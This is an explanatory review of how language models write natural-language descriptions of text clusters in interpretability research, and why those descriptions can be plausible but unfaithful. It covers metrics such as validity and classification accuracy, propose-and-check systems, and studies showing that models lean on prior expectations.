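# Plausible but unfaithful cluster descriptions written by language models

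## How a language model is asked to describe a cluster, and what makes a description unfaithful

A cluster description is a short statement, in ordinary language, of what the texts in a group have in common and what sets them apart from other texts. A clustering algorithm groups texts that have similar representations in a language model, but it does not name the groups. Human annotators used to write the names. Researchers now often have a second language model, the describer, read a sample of the texts and propose a rule such as "the text asks for legal advice". The proposals are fluent and usually sound right, but some are wrong or fit only part of the group, and a reader cannot tell which ones from the wording.

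### From vectors to clusters

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in a small model and several thousand in a large one). It computes a new vector for the token at every layer. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. When two vectors lie close together, the model is treating the two tokens alike at that layer, whatever the reason. To represent a whole sentence, researchers average its token vectors or use the vector of a special token that stands for the entire input, as *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) does.

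In latent concept analysis, researchers cluster these vectors and then work out what each cluster means. Later work follows the procedure set out in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). Earlier studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had mostly looked for properties chosen in advance, such as parts of speech, an approach that cannot find a category nobody had thought of. Dalvi and colleagues instead ran 250,000 sentences of news text through the model, dropped function words and frequent words, and kept the vectors of about 210,000 tokens. Their algorithm starts with every token in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. They stopped it at 1,000 clusters.

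Decimal numbers fell into separate clusters by whether they expressed percentages or sums of money, although the strings of digits look the same. Ready-made labels were of limited use. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a standard linguistic category if at least 90% of its tokens carried that category's tag. Parts of speech were the best-matching set of tags, and they matched only 30% of the clusters. Most of the rest needed a new description.

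The choice of clustering algorithm affects how well the clusters can be described. Merging groups step by step requires about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so many researchers use K-means, which places a fixed number of centre points and assigns each vector to the nearest one. K-means can handle far more data but may give less coherent groups. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, try to avoid this trade-off by learning a codebook of concepts. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, use a method that looks for dense regions and leaves the tokens between them unassigned. In their median case, the clusters included only 45% of the tokens. An incoherent cluster has no good description, so a language model that gives it a neat one is describing it unfaithfully.

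### From clusters to rules

In the BERT study, people described the clusters. Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences in which the words occurred, and found 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Many clusters needed several labels. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names, each at the start of a sentence, has four: German origin, football, first name, and first word of the sentence. Any one of these labels would be a plausible description of the cluster but would leave out the other three properties.

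Such work is slow. *ConceptX* (2022) sped it up with automatic labels for familiar linguistic categories, but still used a human annotator. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) clustered token vectors from three models trained on program code, using K-means with 350 clusters. They had students label 500 clusters by hand, then gave the task to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Their early prompts listed the tokens without the code around them. GPT-4o labelled a cluster of "<" signs "Opening Bracket", when in that code the sign placed a constraint on a data type. The error is plausible because "<" does look like an opening bracket, and only the missing context shows that the label is wrong.

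Sharma and colleagues then added the lines of code in which the tokens appeared, worked examples, and clarifications for awkward cases. An expert annotator judged 95.8% of the resulting labels acceptable and rated 83.2% of the semantic tags better than the human ones. The annotator compared each label with the cluster it was meant to fit, but nobody counted how many tokens outside that cluster the label would also fit.

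The prompt includes only tokens from the cluster, so any property those tokens share fits as a description, even that they are all pieces of Java. Negative examples, which are tokens from outside the cluster, rule out most of these descriptions. A contrastive prompt includes negative examples or at least tells the describer to distinguish the cluster from other clusters.

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for describing a cluster. The system splits the outputs of language models into fragments, labels the function of each fragment, and clusters the labels. A separate embedding model produces the vectors, so the clusters reflect the wording of the labels and not the inner workings of the model under evaluation. Kim and colleagues instruct the describer to condense a group of related statements into one clear and precise sentence that is specific to the group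 and distinguishes it from the contrastive answers of other groups. The describer must then write a name of at most ten words that fits most of the statements. The prompt ends with a warning to study both the statements and the contrastive statements carefully, but the data template has a place only for the group's own statements. If the system used the template as printed, the describer had to distinguish the group from statements it could not see.

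Anthropic's Clio, a tool for summarising how people use the company's assistant Claude, gives the model that describes a cluster examples from outside it for contrast. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, the model receives a random sample of conversation summaries from the cluster and another sample from other clusters, then writes a short title and a two-sentence summary. Clio also groups clusters under broader headings. According to *Clio* (2024), the model that proposes these headings is also given the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood it is working on.

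### Testing the rule

To test the proposed description, a researcher gives a checker new texts from inside and outside the cluster without revealing which are which. The checker, either a person or another language model, decides whether the description is true of each text.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, clustered sentences from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, then had language models describe the clusters and test the descriptions. They averaged the token vectors within each sentence and grouped the sentences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a few active features out of a larger set. They kept the set unusually small, between 5 and 50 features, so that each feature works as a cluster. The describer, OpenAI's o4-mini, received 200 sentences per cluster: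 the 100 that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random members. It had to state what the category includes and excludes, although it was shown no sentences from outside the cluster. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then used the description to sort a mixture of sentences from inside and outside the cluster.

Venhoff and colleagues also asked a human annotator to describe 15 of the clusters without seeing the model's labels. Eight pairs of labels matched exactly, six matched in part and one did not match. When the labels differed, the human tended to name the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") and the model the mental operation ("Applying Known Formulas"). Venhoff and colleagues prefer the model's version, which suits their question about kinds of reasoning. But they had instructed the describing model to look for a cognitive function and the checking model to disregard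 the surface topic, so both were steered towards that reading. The full or partial match on 14 of the 15 labels is decent evidence that the labels make sense to people, but weaker evidence that the sentences in each cluster share an operation rather than a topic.

The checker's scores are also less reliable when a description is vague. Agreement between human graders and the models that scored the categories was between 0.45 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.80 or more on well-defined categories.

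Some tests of cluster descriptions use only members of the cluster. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters tokens in context, sampled 30 random members from each of twelve clusters and marked each one as on or off the cluster's theme. In seven clusters more than 90% were on theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. This is useful evidence that the clusters are coherent, but it does not show whether the labels also fit tokens outside the cluster. The label "English text" might have scored close to 100% on every cluster.

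### Plausible and faithful

A description is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is accurate. It is faithful if it is true of the cluster's members and false of non-members, even on examples chosen to break it. Language models are very good at writing plausible descriptions. *LangLasso* (2026), a paper on an interactive tool for explaining clusters, lists "misleading fluency", or persuasive language that hides factual mistakes, among the main risks of model-written descriptions. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) covers a wider class of explanations and concludes that those written by language models are more plausible than those produced by other methods, but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

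A plausible description can be far from faithful. Feldhus and Kopf describe an early project in which GPT-4 wrote a readable English explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons, or individual units, in an older model called GPT-2 XL. A second model then tried to predict from the explanation alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. Only about 1,000 explanations (0.3%) scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Bad explanations are not the only possible cause of the low scores, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things and the predicting model also makes mistakes.

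A cluster's description can be only partly checked against the truth. The algorithm records which texts it put in the group, and with K-means the rule of membership is also known. A text belongs to the cluster if its vector lies nearer to that cluster's centre than to any other. But that rule is a statement about hundreds of numbers. The researcher wants the true separator, the property of the texts that decides which side of the boundary they fall on, and this is not recorded anywhere. There may be several such properties at once, as with the footballers' names, or none that people can express. Dalvi and colleagues allow for this last possibility when they discuss clusters that their annotators could not interpret.

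Whether a description is faithful has to be inferred from tests. It counts against a description if it fits texts outside the cluster or fails to fit texts inside it, and enough errors of either kind are reason to reject it. Passing a test supports a description only to the extent that the description could have failed.

### Three rules for one cluster

The usual measures are simple fractions. Let p be the share of positive examples of which the description is true, and q the share of negative examples of which it is true. Then:

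validity = p − q

recall = p

precision = (positives that match) / (all examples that match)

Validity runs from −1 to 1, and a description true of every text, or of none, has a validity of 0. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, precision equals p / (p + q). Many papers, including Venhoff and colleagues', also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

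In an invented example, a cluster contains 100 texts, and the property that truly separates it from other texts is "gives step-by-step instructions". Eighty of the texts happen to be recipes, and the other twenty explain tasks such as changing a tyre or setting up a printer. A checker applies three candidate rules to these 100 texts and to 100 random texts from outside the cluster. Rule A is "is about cooking", rule B is "gives step-by-step instructions", and rule C is "is informative and may concern practical matters".

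| Rule | True inside (of 100) | True outside (of 100) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cooking | 80 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| B: step-by-step instructions | 97 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| C: informative, perhaps practical | 100 | 60 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Even the correct rule misses three members and admits five outsiders, because checkers misjudge some texts.

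Precision does not distinguish rule A from rule B. Of the texts that match A, 80 out of 84 are in the cluster; for B it is 97 out of 102. Both round to 0.95, and the figure for A, the wrong rule, is slightly higher. Precision does not count the twenty cluster members that A misses. A more realistic mixture of texts would not help. With nine outside texts for every inside one, the same match rates give a precision of 0.69 for A and 0.68 for B. Both figures drop sharply although the rules are unchanged, which is another reason for caution when comparing precision between studies. Validity stays at 0.76 for A and 0.92 for B whatever the mixture.

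Recall separates A from B, but it ranks C highest, even though C is nearly useless as a description. F1 ranks the three correctly but still gives vague descriptions fairly high scores. On this test, a rule that is true of every text would get an F1 of 0.67 and a validity of 0. Validity separates the three most clearly here, with B well ahead and C far behind.

Validity alone doesn't establish that a description is faithful. A researcher who had only rule A would see a respectable score of 0.76 and a cluster in which four out of five texts are recipes, and might well look no further. If the describer was shown ten members drawn at random, there is roughly a one in ten chance that all ten were recipes. The random texts from outside the cluster are also an easy test of rule A, since few of them are about food. Near-miss negatives, such as restaurant reviews, would be a much harder test. Rule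 B is also provisional, because "addresses the reader with commands" would pick out almost the same texts, and it takes a recipe written in the third person to tell the two apart.

A description can go wrong in five main ways. It may name the most noticeable feature of the examples when something else separates them, as rule A does. It may repeat what the model would have guessed without reading the examples. It may be so general or so hedged that hardly any text could contradict it, as rule C is. It may change when the samples, their order or the prompt's wording change. And it may score well on an easy test but fail on examples picked to challenge it.

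Researchers disagree about what causes these errors and therefore about how to fix them. Some treat the language model's descriptions as guesses, and think bad ones do little harm as long as somebody checks each guess against many more texts than the model saw. Others think the model mostly writes what it already expects, so its guesses share a bias and checking can only choose among them. A third group would have a statistical method find what distinguishes the cluster and use the model only to put it into words.

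## The view that checking proposals against more examples is enough

Recognising a good description is easier than thinking of one. The describer has to find the right property after reading a few texts, while the checker only has to decide whether a stated property is true of a text, which it can easily do hundreds of times. With a good checker, a researcher can therefore collect many guesses, most of them bad, and keep those that score best.

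A describer that is usually wrong can still be useful if it makes many guesses. If one guess in twenty is right, a batch of 60 independent guesses would include at least one right guess about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The real figure is lower because guesses from one model share the same tendencies, so they are not independent.

Checking can also overcome what the describer expected to find. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, write the problem in the form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a rule once the evidence is in:

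P(rule | texts and labels) ∝ P(rule) × P(label 1 | text 1, rule) × P(label 2 | text 2, rule) × …

Each label records whether a text lies inside or outside the cluster. The describer's expectation enters only once, as P(rule), while every checked text adds another factor. In the invented cluster of instructions, most texts are recipes. If half the checked texts come from inside the cluster and half from outside, each one multiplies the odds of "gives step-by-step instructions" over "is about cooking" by about 1.2 on average. If the describer initially thought the cooking rule 1,000 times more probable, about 40 texts would cancel that preference. But the checker never tests a rule that nobody proposes, and texts on which two rules agree do little to decide between them, however many there are.

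### Sixty proposals and 400 pairs

Zhong and colleagues built a system on this plan. It takes two sets of texts and looks for a statement that is true more often of the first set than of the second. To describe a cluster, they use the cluster as the first set and all other clusters as the second.

The describer was GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020. It could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so each prompt held five texts from each group, followed by the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" for GPT-3 to complete. Without constraints, it tended to make claims about both groups, such as that one is more positive while the other is ungrammatical. A checker cannot test such a claim on a single text, so the researchers blocked the word "group" and cut the answer off at the first comma or full stop.

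The two sets often overlap, and some texts in the first set do not fit even the best description. To avoid confusing the describer with such texts, Zhong and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell the sets apart and favoured texts that it classified confidently. They made ten random selections from each of three pools (the top 5%, the top 20% and the full set) and asked for two completions per selection, which gave 60 proposals. Choosing clear-cut texts makes the contrast easier to see, but it may favour an obvious feature over a subtle one.

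The checker was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It received one text from each set and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?", then answered again with the texts swapped. A pair scored 1 if the answers were yes then no, 0 if they were no then yes, and ½ if they were the same. The swap keeps a tendency to answer yes from inflating the score. The system averaged the scores over 400 random pairs for each proposal, ranked all 60 proposals, and returned the top five.

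### The classification accuracy score

The average over pairs estimates what Zhong and colleagues call classification accuracy (CA). CA is the probability of correctly identifying, from the description, which of two texts comes from the first set when one text is drawn at random from each set. In their definition, a majority of human judges decides whether one text fits the description better than the other. The checker replaces those judges.

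CA is closely related to validity. Suppose the description is a plain yes/no rule and ties count as half. As before, p and q are the shares of positives and negatives of which it is true. A random pair then has three possible outcomes:

- The rule is true of the positive text only. This has probability p(1 − q) and counts as 1.
- The rule is true of both texts or of neither. This has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and counts as ½.
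- The rule is true of the negative text only. This counts as 0.

Adding these up gives

CA = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q) / 2 = (1 + validity) / 2.

The two scores therefore rank such rules in the same order, but CA makes them look better because a useless description has a CA of 0.5, not 0. In the invented example, the cooking rule has a CA of 0.88, the instructions rule has 0.96, and the vague rule ("is informative and may concern practical matters") still has 0.70.

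The formula also shows how much the extra texts reduce sampling error. With 400 independent pairs, the error in the cooking rule's CA is about 0.01, so its 0.08 difference from the instructions rule is very unlikely to be due to chance. With five pairs, the error is about 0.1, so the wrong rule could easily score higher.

### Results on 54 tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 datasets that divide texts into two classes. People had already described the positive class of each, for example as texts about sports or texts against feminism. The researchers graded the system's top five descriptions from A to D for similarity to the human one, without knowing which version of the system had written which description. Each task received the best of its five grades.

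To train the models, they collected 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid crowdworkers to confirm the fit. They then tuned the describer to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that did not, and the checker to distinguish texts that fit a description from texts that did not. Every version with a checker used the tuned one.

| Version | A: same meaning | B: close | C: highly correlated, different meaning | D: unrelated | A or B |
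|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small describer, untuned, no checking | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Small describer, untuned, with checking | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| Small describer, tuned, with checking | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| Large describer, tuned, with checking | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| Fixed list of the 302 descriptions, with checking | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

The models behind these results are long out of date, so the percentages don't show what a current describer can do. The differences between the rows are still informative, because each row changes one part of the system.

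The clearest evidence for checking is in the table's first two rows, where adding the checker to the same describer raises the number of tasks with a close description from 4 to 17. Tuning the describer then adds 16 tasks, and using a larger describer adds 8 more. Better guesses therefore contributed more than checking did, which counts against the claim that checking is enough. Supporters can reply that 60 guesses from a weak model were too few. The table doesn't show how much checking helps a describer that is already good, because Zhong and colleagues did not systematically test a tuned describer without a checker. They noticed, however, that the tuned describer sometimes produced unrelated proposals or fixed on one particular text, and that the checker helped to remove these.

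The last row shows what happens when the proposals don't include the right description. For every task, the "describer" could propose only the same 302 descriptions from the training set. The checker still ranked them and returned five. In 21 of the 54 tasks, the best of the five was highly correlated with the human description but meant something else. A high rank therefore means only that the other proposals scored worse.

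### Correlated but wrong

Grade C covers the errors that readers are most likely to believe. For texts about people who need shelter, the best system's closest answer was "is about earthquake". For offensive texts it was "is a Twitter hate-rant", and for texts about crime it was "is describing clashes". Each answer can score well because it is true of many texts in the class and false of most others, but none names the property that defines the class.

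The best system received a C grade in 7 of 54 tasks (13%) when judged on the best of its five descriptions. The graders could pick the best one because they had the human description for comparison, which a researcher with an unlabelled cluster would not have. When Zhong and colleagues counted only the top-ranked description, the system received a C in 16 tasks (30%), and the share of tasks with a close description fell from 76% to 59%.

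Checking more examples in the same way may not remove these errors. If nearly all the texts about people needing shelter in a dataset are also about earthquakes, the descriptions "is about people needing shelter" and "is about earthquakes" are true of nearly the same texts and get almost equal scores. A thousand more random pairs help only if some include a text that only one description fits, such as one about families made homeless by a flood.

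Some of the errors also came from the checker. For questions that ask about an entity, the best of the top five descriptions was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'". Even when the researchers gave the checker the human descriptions, its scores were well below 1, which reflects both the checker's mistakes and imperfections in those descriptions.

### When the accepted description was wrong

The grades depend on the human description being correct, and in one well-known case it was not. Researchers had used SUBJ, a 2004 dataset, for years to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system proposed "is a quote from a film review" for the "subjective" class and "is a plot summary of a film" for the "objective" class. Zhong and colleagues then checked the paper that introduced the dataset. Its creators had collected 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes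 as subjective text and 5,000 sentences from IMDb plot summaries as mostly objective text.

The system had described how the two classes really differed, while several recent papers had assumed that the label "subjective" was accurate. A test of subjectivity on this dataset is partly a test of recognising film reviews. Two of the best system's six apparent failures were therefore correct answers that received a D because they did not resemble the human descriptions.

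This is good evidence that the method can correct a human expectation. It is weaker evidence for the checker itself, because the record of how the dataset was made settled the question. Clusters of model representations have no such record.

On a dataset of spam text messages, the system reported that spam has "a higher number of hyperlinks". Zhong and colleagues tested this differently, by giving ten of their own research messages that contained links to a classifier trained on the dataset. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. Because only the links changed, the test showed that the classifier relied on them, which ranking existing texts could not have established. The checker contributed little to this success because it could not reliably tell whether a text contained a link. The success was mostly due to the describer, a model 16 times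 larger.

### The test on clusters

Zhong and colleagues also tried the system on clusters. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to compute vectors for 9,992 Wikipedia sentences, which they grouped into 64 clusters. For ten clusters picked at random, an expert read 20 samples from each and wrote a description. Crowdworkers made the judgements used to calculate CA. The system's descriptions had an average CA of 0.80, and the expert's averaged 0.77. If ties count as half, these correspond to validities of 0.60 and 0.54.

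The comparison favours the system. The expert was one of the paper's authors, and after writing his own description he chose the best of the system's top five, so the score of 0.80 belongs to a system whose final answer was picked by a human. The system had also screened its proposals on 400 pairs, while the expert had read 20 samples and had no chance to test his wording. Supporters of checking may say this is the advantage of their method, since a machine can read more than a person will. But a gap of 0.03 across ten clusters is too small to show that the system is better, and the result is only that a person helped by the system did about as well as a person working quickly alone.

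Neither score is close to 1. The clusters may have had unclear boundaries, or the descriptions may have missed something, and CA cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Ratings by people

A second line of support comes from studies in which people often prefer model-written labels to human ones. *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) is an early example that used the ChatGPT of the time to label clusters of BERT's token vectors. Raters found 90.7% of the labels acceptable and judged them at least as good as the human labels in 75.5% of cases. ChatGPT labelled one cluster of words that shared a verb form "Actions/Events in News Articles", which fits words taken from news text but misses the grammar. It also labelled 21 of 26 clusters that human annotators had found uninterpretable. It may have found patterns that the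 annotators missed, but a model that rarely declines to answer would produce the same result.

Sharma and colleagues report high marks for GPT-4o's labels of code-model clusters, but the marks all came from one expert. The expert answered questions such as whether "GPT-4o's syntactic label" was superior to the human one, and so knew which label came from the model. The expert preferred the model's syntactic labels in only 38.4% of cases, less than half the rate for its semantic tags. The expert could also answer "Same", so the remaining syntactic labels were not all worse. Still, the model's advantage was largest for semantic tags, which leave the most room for style and detail, and much smaller for syntactic labels, where the grammar of the programming language limits what a label can say.

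A rater who sees a label next to the members of a cluster can judge whether it fits them and whether it reads well. This roughly measures recall, mixed with an impression of the writing. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), for example, annotators judged whether the theme a model had assigned to a post matched the post, and on posts from the social network Bluesky it did about 90% of the time. Like the on-theme counts in *Towards Spectroscopy*, this doesn't measure how many texts outside the cluster a label also fits.

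Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, combined ratings with a test of how well the descriptions separate the groups. They took 100 published surveys of research fields, whose authors had grouped papers by shared references and described each group. They rebuilt the collections and the groups, then had language models write new descriptions. In some versions, the models received the papers already sorted into groups. In one version, called Blind, they received only the survey's search query and the number of groups.

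Two evaluators compared 25 descriptions from each version with the human ones for coherence, specificity, faithfulness to the evidence and usefulness. They rated the versions that had seen sorted papers above the human descriptions, and the human descriptions above Blind, which they marked down for invented references. BERTScore, a standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning, distinguished the versions less well, and all of them, including Blind, scored above 0.8 against the human text. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, the weakest system averaged 0.899 on the same measure, although its best answer was unrelated to the human one in 44 of 54 tasks. Scores from different studies are not strictly comparable, but a description of the wrong thing can clearly get a high BERTScore.

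Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez then assigned each paper to the description whose vector was most similar to its own and compared the result with the actual groups. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The median was 0.18 for the version that received all the sorted papers, 0.05 for Blind and 0.05 for the human descriptions. Sorted papers helped considerably, but even the best descriptions recovered little of the grouping. This may be partly because shared references defined the groups, and a paper's references need not match its wording. The human authors were also at a disadvantage because they had described their original groups and were writing for readers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez therefore warn against treating the scores as a general comparison of models and experts.

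Another way to test whether a label distinguishes a cluster is to ask people to pick it out from labels of other clusters. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, did this with 50 clusters in each of four fields. Their system already automatically sent a label back for rewriting if its vector was closer to another cluster's key terms than to those of its own cluster. Annotators saw a cluster's leading papers and journals and chose among four labels, three of them from random other clusters. The study compared the model's labels only with lists of keywords, so it does not show how they compare with labels written by people.

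| Field | Right choice with model-written labels | Right choice with keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Oncology | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 82% | 94% |

The annotators, who wrote the paper, found the model's labels quicker to use but chose correctly more often with the keywords in three of the four fields. Most of the differences were a few clusters, and some of the correct choices with keywords came from matching a technical term in the list to the same term in a title. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model's labels do about as well as keywords and are easier to read. The test was also easy because the alternatives were random, so a fairly loose label could still be the best of the four.

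## The view that the model writes what it already expects

Researchers call what the describer expects before it sees any examples its prior. On this view, most errors in cluster descriptions begin with the describer taking its rule from the prior and using the examples for little more than illustration. If the describer would write much the same description without reading the texts, checking its proposals only picks the best of a biased set.

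One way to test this is to take the examples away and see whether the descriptions get worse.

### Five tasks, with and without examples

Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, ran this test on five tasks. In each one, a language model proposed hypotheses, or rules for telling a positive class from a negative one. The positive classes were:

- comments that make an online conversation unhealthy
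- funny posts from a joke forum on Reddit
- hotel reviews by people who had really stayed there
- chest X-rays that show pneumonia
- pairs of an image and a question that lead a model to report an object that is not in the image

The main describer was GPT-4o, which wrote five hypotheses per task by each of three methods. In simple prompting, it read 30 labelled examples and wrote all five at once. In iterative refinement, the researchers scored its hypotheses on separate labelled data, then showed it the best five with their scores and asked for better ones. They repeated this three times. The third method, HypoGeniC, collects examples that the current hypotheses get wrong and prompts the model for a new hypothesis that accounts for them.

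Each method also had a version without examples. That version's prompt described the task, such as telling whether a reviewer had stayed at the hotel, but included no reviews. GPT-4o then used the hypotheses to classify several hundred new items per task, half of them positive. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Best hypothesis, without examples | Best, with | Average hypothesis, without | Average, with | All five together, without | All five, with |
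|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 68.62 | 68.56 | 62.12 | 62.72 | 66.32 | 65.74 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.76 | 66.68 | 67.90 | 68.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 63.76 | 63.04 | 66.18 | 65.18 |

The version without examples scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons, though never by more than 1.5 points. Two other models gave similar results under simple prompting. The best hypotheses from Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 64.98% without examples and 63.80% with them. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 64.4% and 64.1% on the four tasks it did not refuse.

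None of these hypotheses was very good. With classes of equal size, an accuracy of 68.6% corresponds to a validity of only 0.37. The examples could have led to better hypotheses, unless no single rule could do much better.

Liu, Yu and He also had a language model rate the hypotheses from 1 to 5. Averaged over the three methods, helpfulness was 4.01 without examples and 3.95 with them, and novelty was 2.67 without examples and 2.45 with them. The helpfulness ratings carry little information, because for two of the methods all 25 hypotheses written without examples received exactly 4. Nine people then compared pairs of hypotheses on the three text tasks and chose the ones written without examples slightly more often.

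The wording of the hypotheses reveals more than the ratings do. In a randomly selected pair for the hotel task, both hypotheses begin "Truthful reviews often mention both positive and negative aspects of the stay". GPT-4o wrote one after reading 30 or more reviews and the other after reading none.

Iterative refinement gave the best results both with and without examples. Even in the version without examples, it used labelled data to score hypotheses. Liu, Yu and He conclude that the data were useful for selecting hypotheses but not for writing them. Supporters of checking would expect the data to help with selection, and supporters of the prior view would expect them not to help with writing.

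### Flipped labels

A model that uses the examples could also be equally accurate with and without them. GPT-4o's training text contains a great deal about rude comments and the signs of pneumonia. If its expectations are already correct, the examples will lead it to the same rule it would have written without them. Only a case where the data contradict the model's expectation can show whether it uses the examples.

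Liu, Yu and He created such cases by swapping the labels, so that healthy comments appeared as unhealthy and vice versa. A hypothesis that followed the swapped examples would describe the wrong class, so the shares p and q would change places and accuracy would fall from 68.56% to about 31%. Under simple prompting, it fell only to 65.15%. When they attached a label to each example instead of listing the examples in two groups, swapping the labels made almost no difference (67.88% against 67.49%).

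Hotel reviews were a partial exception. Accuracy fell about 4.5 points below the level without examples, and when GPT-4o used all five hypotheses together, swapping the labels changed nearly half of its predictions. The labels therefore clearly influenced the descriptions in this task. The result also shows a weakness in the main comparison, since two sets of hypotheses can have similar accuracy and still classify many individual texts differently.

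This is the best evidence in the study for a strong prior, but two features of the test exaggerate the effect. The first is the checker's prompt, which asked whether the comment was unhealthy in light of the hypothesis. GPT-4o could answer from its own concept of an unhealthy comment even when the hypothesis was backwards. Liu, Yu and He noticed this problem and repeated the comparison with and without examples, using a stricter prompt that asked only whether the text matched the stated pattern. Average accuracy was 66.9% without examples and 66.0% with them, but the differences were larger on individual tasks. Examples raised accuracy on X-rays from 75.6% to 80.8% and lowered it on image questions from 63.1% to 57.5%. The stricter check covered only correctly labelled examples, so it doesn't measure how much examples with swapped labels changed the hypotheses.

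The second is that the describer's prompt still contained the name of the class. GPT-4o had to explain what makes comments unhealthy while reading polite comments under the heading "Unhealthy comments". If it writes about insults anyway, its answer fits the question even though it misdescribes the examples. A person given this prompt might also assume that somebody had mixed up the labels.

Other studies have swapped labels and asked models for predictions instead of rules, with mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed inverted sentiment labels in 51.6% and 52.6% of cases on two datasets, which is close to chance. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models that only saw examples in the prompt struggled severely, while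 models with additional training did much better. But every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned flipped labels from examples when the task was to understand a given context. A strong prior is therefore common, but examples can override it in some tasks.

### The case study with six examples

Liu, Yu and He end with a small experiment, repeated with 50 random seeds. They gave the model six examples of positive sentiment, then replaced up to five of them with negative texts that kept the positive label. The model had to write a hypothesis about positive sentiment and list the examples that supported it.

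When five of the six examples were false, the average number of genuine positive examples on the model's list fell to about one, because only one was left to cite. The drop therefore doesn't show that the contrary evidence gradually weakened the model's expectation. Liu, Yu and He report that the model consistently avoided the false examples, so it based its hypothesis on the one text that fitted. The number of genuine examples on the list began to change only when three of the six were false, presumably because until then there were still enough to choose from.

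The model must have read the examples, because it could not have avoided the negative texts without identifying them as negative. The expected rule determined which examples counted as evidence, but the model did not ignore the data.

### How an expectation turns into a description

The case study suggests how the prior produces a plausible but unfaithful description. Something in the prompt makes one stock hypothesis much more likely than the alternatives. The describer writes that hypothesis down and then cites the examples that fit, so the description looks like a conclusion drawn from them.

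A label word can start this process, as "positive sentiment" did here, and so can a general hint about the topic. A single familiar text or token can also start it, even when nothing in the instructions points to an answer. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled a cluster of "<" signs "Opening Bracket", which is probably an error of this kind.

*Patterns Over Principles* (2025) describes a model that was shown words encoded with the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y. The model tried to explain the code as a shift, the best-known simple cipher, in which every letter moves the same number of places. Two letters are enough to rule out a shift here, because one that turns A into Z would turn B into A. The paper also reports that a model mistook addition in base 7 or base 9 for addition in base 8, or for an ordinary sum with a constant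 added.

A model may keep a stock hypothesis for too long. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960. He told them that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many settled on "increasing even numbers" when the rule was "any increasing sequence". Testing 8-10-12 cannot reveal the mistake, because it fits both rules. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had language models play similar games and found that the more a model tested cases that fitted its current guess, the less likely it was to find the rule. Wrong answers from the model that ran the game had a negligible effect. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) cautions, citing later research on Wason's task, that testing cases that fit is not always a sign of bias. The comparison with cluster descriptions is also loose, since a describer usually cannot ask for texts beyond those it receives.

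Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report a related pattern in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*. When they showed GPT-4 the examples that its rule got wrong, it tended to add exceptions instead of starting again. In one case, its first rule removed the number 2 from a list. Its revised rule removed the number 6 if there was one, and otherwise the number 2. Revisions of this kind did not correct a first rule that was completely wrong.

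### Clusters have no name

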